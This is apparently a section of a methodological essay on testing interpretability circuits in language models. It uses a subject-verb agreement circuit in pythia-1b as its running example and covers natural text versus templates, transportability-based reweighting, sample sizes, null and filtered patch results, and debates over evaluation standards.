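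A larger corpus reduces the risk of mistaking a local pattern for a general one, but it may not separate properties that usually occur together. On Quora, neuron 221 might respond to song titles or to questions that begin "What is the meaning". A researcher could test this by writing a question about the meaning of a dream and a plain statement that mentions a song. Quora may contain similar sentences, but the researcher would need to have both explanations in mind before knowing to search for such sentences.

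## What natural-data experiments can and cannot establish

If someone claims that the agreement circuit in pythia-1b chooses the verb in every English sentence, one ordinary kind of sentence on which the circuit fails would refute the claim, even if the circuit had worked on many templates. The much weaker claim that the circuit works somewhere outside its template needs only a few successes, which the WikiText openings provide. Most claims that researchers care about fall between these two. They are about how well the circuit works on ordinary text as a whole, which depends on how often each kind of sentence occurs.

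Natural text is useful even when researchers can't patch it. It contains constructions that a template's designer didn't think of, such as the split apostrophe in "I've" that affected the induction heads. Researchers can also measure how common each construction is, for example by counting adverbs in a corpus, without writing counterfactual versions of the sentences.

### Combining measured effects with natural frequencies

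Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a license to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a new population in which researchers can conduct only observational studies. They complain that most writing on external validity lists "threats", or ways a result might fail to carry over, and rarely states the assumptions under which it would. They suggest that listing threats makes an author look prudent, while stating assumptions attracts criticism. Researchers who warn in a limitations section that a circuit "may not generalize to natural text" are listing a threat in this sense, and the warning gives readers no way to work out what to expect.

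In the simplest case, two populations differ only in their mix of contexts. One example in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) involves two populations with different age distributions. If a treatment works better on younger people, researchers can measure its effect at each age in the experiment and then weight these effects by the ages in the new population. For a language model, the same calculation is

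effect on natural text = sum over contexts of (share of natural text × effect in that context)

Controlled prompts give the effects, and natural text gives the shares.

The agreement circuit has a sufficiency of 83% on its original template and 42% when an adverb comes just before the verb. Yao and colleagues report the scores behind these percentages. The first three rows below give the average log probability of the original sentence's correct verb minus that of the other verb:

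| | No adverb | Adverb before the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 3.48 | 3.70 |
| Original sentence with the circuit patched | −2.30 | 0.56 |
| Partner sentence | −3.48 | −3.87 |
| Shift caused by the patch | 5.78 | 3.14 |
| Shift needed for a complete switch | 6.96 | 7.57 |

Sufficiency is the fourth row divided by the fifth. Suppose that 20% of natural cases have an adverb before the verb. This share is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. Because sufficiency is a ratio of two averages, we have to pool the shifts first and divide afterwards:

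shift caused by the patch = 0.8 × 5.78 + 0.2 × 3.14 = 5.25

shift needed for a complete switch = 0.8 × 6.96 + 0.2 × 7.57 = 7.08

sufficiency = 5.25 / 7.08 ≈ 74%

The circuit's average sufficiency would be 81% if adverbs occurred in 5% of cases and 61% if they occurred in half. It would fall to 50% only if they occurred in about 78% of cases. The adverb failure therefore shows that the circuit does not handle every sentence, but it lowers the average only modestly unless sentences with adverbs are very common.

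The calculation assumes that only the listed contexts matter. Once we know whether a sentence has an adverb before the verb, it must make no further difference whether the sentence came from a template or a newspaper. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects to a target population* (2016) calls this condition S-admissibility. The WikiText openings scored 82%, which is some evidence that the condition holds for sentences without adverbs. Changing the words also made little difference. The circuit scored 82% with 13 new subject nouns in the original template, and 85% with 36 new pairs of verbs.

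Sentence structure matters somewhat more. The pooled figure would be 73% if all adverb-free natural sentences behaved like "The guard", where the circuit scored 78%, and 81% if they all behaved like "The guard that liked the doctor", where it scored 89%. The 42% is less certain than either of these, because it comes from one template and six adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "never". We don't know whether "still" or "probably" would have the same effect.

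Researchers can also easily choose the wrong contexts. A researcher who recorded only sentence length might attribute the adverb failure to length and predict a low score for a corpus of long sentences, even though the circuit still scored 88% with two extra adjectives. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) recommends drawing a causal graph and marking where the two populations may differ. For the agreement circuit, the researcher would have to decide whether the corpora differ in the feature that affects the circuit or only in one that tends to accompany that feature.

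The experiments must also cover every context in the natural text. In "The guard and the doctor are", the subject is plural although neither noun is. The circuit's neurons at the subject detect plural nouns, so they may not help here, and none of the templates tests such sentences. The formula then has their share of the text but no measured effect to multiply it by. The researcher can either run the missing experiment or exclude these sentences from the claim.

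Fixed shares are enough in this example because a patch can't change the words already in the model's input. But steering a chat model through a whole reply may change which constructions it generates, and these become context for the rest of the reply. Frequencies counted in ordinary replies would then be the wrong weights. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) discusses a case in which the weights have to depend on the treatment.

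Researchers can test some contexts more often than they occur naturally, then weight the results to correct for this. If adverb sentences make up 20% of the natural sentences, researchers could make them half of the test sentences and give them a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, with a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the others. Asiaee uses weights of this kind to correct for focusing on likely failures, but estimating the average can then require more tests. In one experiment with a compressed digit-recognition network, it took 131 tests instead of 64 to establish that the network was at least 90% faithful. Oversampling is worth the extra tests when the aim is to find failures.

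Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools. They ask whether transportability criteria could predict which prompts a model edit will affect before anyone makes the edit. Reweighting can produce such a prediction for the agreement circuit. To make and test this prediction, someone would need to replace the assumed 20% with a real count, predict the circuit's sufficiency on a random sample of sentences, write a partner for each sentence, and run the patch. A large prediction error would mean that the list is missing some relevant context.

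### What more natural text can't settle

In a collection of restaurant reviews, every complaint might be about the service and all the praise about the food. Patching an activation from a complaint into a favorable review would then transfer both the sentiment and the topic. If the predicted rating fell, the activation might hold either one, and more reviews of the same kind wouldn't show which.

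Sparse shift autoencoders learn separate directions from pairs of texts that differ in unknown ways. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't recover them separately. They compare this to having two iron filings, one of which is magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. If every review either praises the food or complains about the service, the equivalent of the magnet is a review that praises the service or complains about the food.

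Real collections usually contain a few texts that break the usual pairing of sentiment and topic. If 1% of reviews do, a random sample of 1,000 has about ten that can separate sentiment from topic. The other 990 make the average more precise but don't help decide between the explanations, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Writing a hundred reviews with the rare combinations is more efficient, provided the researcher checks that they don't produce unnatural activations.

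Experiments on natural text also can't prove that an explanation is the only one. They can rule out explanations that fail on the text, but not others that fit equally well. On the John-and-Mary task, Asiaee found that a 3-head circuit did almost as well as the 13-head circuit, with a recovery of 96.4% against 97.2%. Testing both on web text might widen the gap between their scores, but if it didn't, we would be no closer to choosing between them. Joshi and colleagues point out that a claim of uniqueness requires ruling out the alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms. For instance, one could claim that no other set of up to 13 heads does as well, but would then have to search for such a set.

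A good result on WikiText doesn't show that the circuit in pythia-1b is the complete agreement mechanism. The model has at least one known alternative route, through attention head L15 H2. That head scores 14% on the lower of necessity and sufficiency, compared with 67% for the circuit's own head, L13 H7. This is one of the reasons Yao and colleagues give for not regarding their circuit as complete.

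#### How many sentences are enough?

A natural sample can miss a context altogether. If a context makes up a share f of the text, the probability that n random items contain no example of it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a context with a frequency of 1% and a sample of 80 items, this is

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

So there is a 45% chance of missing the context. The researcher would need 299 random items for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and one example is hardly enough to measure an effect. Getting about 30 examples would take around 3,000 items.

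The same reasoning applies to a perfect score. If a patch works on all 80 items of a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). That is reassuring if failures are harmless, but less so if the patch is part of a safety monitor that processes a million conversations a day.

These figures apply only to random samples, and Yao and colleagues selected their 80 WikiText openings, none of which has an adverb such as "often" before the verb. If such adverbs occurred in 20% of cases, fewer than one in 50 million random samples of 80 would contain none. Either they are much rarer than that, or the selection removed them. We can't determine which from the sample, so we can't use it to set the weights for the transport calculation. It makes sense to use two collections, a curated one for patching and an unfiltered random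 one for counting.

### When a patch has no effect

Suppose a researcher patches the agreement circuit in 80 sentences from news articles and the model's preference between the verbs hardly changes. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't use the circuit on news. But this is only one of at least four explanations, and they call for different follow-up experiments:

| Explanation | Controlled follow-up | Expected result if it is right |
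|---|---|---|
| The counterfactual is poor | Run the model on the partner sentences without a patch | The model doesn't clearly prefer the other verb |
| The positions don't match | Patch the same components at every token from the subject to the verb | The effect appears |
| Other components compensate | Patch them as well, or hold them at their original values | The effect appears |
| The mechanism is absent | Turn the failing sentences into a template and search for a circuit there | Different components carry the number |

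The check on the partner sentences should come first because it takes little work and can make the other checks unnecessary. If the model has no clear preference on the partner sentence, even a perfect patch would have nothing to transfer. This could easily happen with odd partners such as "The islands of Hispaniola".

A mismatch of positions is plausible because number information spreads across tokens. At the end of training, head L13 H7 takes roughly half as much of it from the preposition as from the subject. In a long news sentence, the model may have copied the number to several other tokens. Patching only the subject after that might have little effect, since the head could still read the original number from one of the copies. Patching every token between the subject and the verb would show this, but it only works if the two sentences are the same length.

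Compensation takes two forms, which need different follow-up experiments. In the first, a parallel route carries the original number with or without the patch, so the researcher has to patch that route together with the circuit. In pythia-1b, L15 H2 is the obvious candidate for this route. In the second, a backup component, like the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, takes over only after the intervention. Holding that component at its value from the unpatched run should make the missing effect appear.

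The claim that the mechanism is absent needs positive evidence. If three other checks fail to turn up an effect, absence becomes more likely, but there may be another explanation that nobody has considered. Finding out what the model does instead is more convincing. One quick test is whether the circuit's neurons at the subject still respond to plural nouns in the news sentences. If they do, at least the first part of the mechanism is active, and the problem is in a later part.

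The adverb failure is easier to interpret than a failure on news would be, because it comes from a template. The partner sentences were good, since the model preferred the other verb by 3.87, and the two sentences in each pair line up token for token. The remaining explanation is that other components are involved, either at the adverb or along a parallel route. Yao and colleagues propose a follow-up that would look for them. If patching new neurons at the adverb together with the earlier part of the circuit reversed the preference, only the last step would differ between the two kinds of sentence. If no such neurons were found, L15 H2 would be the next place to look.

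### When a patch works on the correct answers

Positive results need similar care, particularly if the researcher has kept only the items that the model answers correctly. This filter often removes few templated prompts, but it may remove many natural ones, and those it removes are not a random sample.

A circuit might handle half of all natural sentences and get 95% of them right, while the model guesses between two verbs on the rest. Out of 100 sentences, the model would get about 47 or 48 right because of the circuit and 25 right by luck. Keeping only the sentences it gets right would raise the circuit's share of the sample from 50% to 66% without any change in the model, because the filter selects the sentences on which the proposed mechanism is most likely to operate.

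The errors in pythia-1b show which sentences a study might lose by filtering out the pairs a model gets wrong. The fully trained model was right on 94.8% of the template's 192 pairs. In its errors, the nearby noun differed in number from the subject, as in "The guard near the doctors". Yao and colleagues kept these pairs in their averages. Without them, the scores would have covered fewer of the sentences in which agreement is hardest, and natural text has many such sentences.

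A successful patch on filtered items has several possible explanations. The circuit may work on the whole population, or only on sentences that are easy for the model. The model may also have produced some of its correct answers without the circuit, even though patching it still pushed the output toward the other answer. The patch could also act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which would give the same result, and filtering doesn't prevent this.

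The researcher should report how many items the filter removed and run the same patch on them. This works as long as the model's preference differs between the original sentence and its partner, even if the model favors the wrong verb in one of them. If the circuit scores about the same on the removed items, the filter had little effect on the result.

If the score is much lower, the unedited sentences show only that something went wrong, but a controlled edit can help explain why. For example, a discarded sentence that begins "The label on the boxes" can be edited to begin "The label on the box". The model will probably now choose the right verb. If ablating the circuit weakens the model's preference for the singular verb by about the same amount in both versions, the circuit still worked in the original, and the plural "boxes" outweighed its effect by some other route. If ablation has much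 less effect in the version with "boxes", the circuit works less well when a plural noun is nearby.

### Which tests should count

Some researchers think nobody should make a general claim about a mechanism before testing it on natural text, mainly because templates share their writer's blind spots. Someone who thinks of agreement as a relation between a subject and a verb will vary the subject and the verb, and may not think of adverbs. Joshi and colleagues list failures that fit this concern. Edits to a model's stored facts, steering vectors, and probes had all worked on the inputs used to develop them, but the edits failed when researchers paraphrased the prompt, the steering vectors had the wrong strength on unfamiliar data, and the probes failed when the data changed.

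The weakness of this position is that natural text is not necessarily varied. Under a rule requiring one test on natural text before publication, the agreement circuit would have passed on the WikiText openings, and the test would not have revealed the adverb failure.

Others argue that researchers learn more by varying templates systematically, and the results so far largely support this view. The failures on repeated names, long lists and adverbs all came from altered templates. In each case the researchers knew what they had changed, which suggested why the failure occurred. If a failure had appeared on a news article instead, they would soon have needed a template to investigate it.

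But systematic variation finds only the failures someone thinks to look for, and it doesn't show how much they matter. The circuit's overall sufficiency could be 81% or 61% depending on how common adverbs are, which templates can't measure. The transport calculation needs both kinds of data, so it makes little sense to ask which is better in general. For a claim about how a model computes something, it seems best to vary the template first, then read a random sample of natural text for constructions the templates left out.

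A third group doubts that either test is right. In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for judging interpretability by what it achieves. As Joshi and colleagues describe the proposal, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge methods by behavior on those tasks. Internal measures, such as how sparse a set of features is, often reveal little about what the model has learned. On this view, if a circuit helps someone detect deception or correct a fault, it matters less whether it is the circuit the model "really" uses.

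Joshi and colleagues reply that this assumes what it tries to avoid, because a different internal explanation might solve the proxy equally well and fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse-autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed. They think the training data had not narrowed down which features would carry over, and that analyzing the assumptions would have made the failure predictable.

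This reply is strong against anyone who tests a tool in one setting and relies on it in another, but weaker against someone who tests the tool where they intend to use it. For example, a company that wants to flag false statements in its customer-service chats can test the tool on a random sample of those chats without knowing which algorithm the model uses. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing partly addresses the reliability problem. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether their own framework can predict in advance which changes in the data will cause failures.

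However, the company can't test the tool directly in a setting that doesn't exist yet. If it plans to offer legal advice next year, it has no legal advice chats to sample. It can only ask what the tool's success on customer service depends on, and whether those conditions will still hold when customers ask about contracts.
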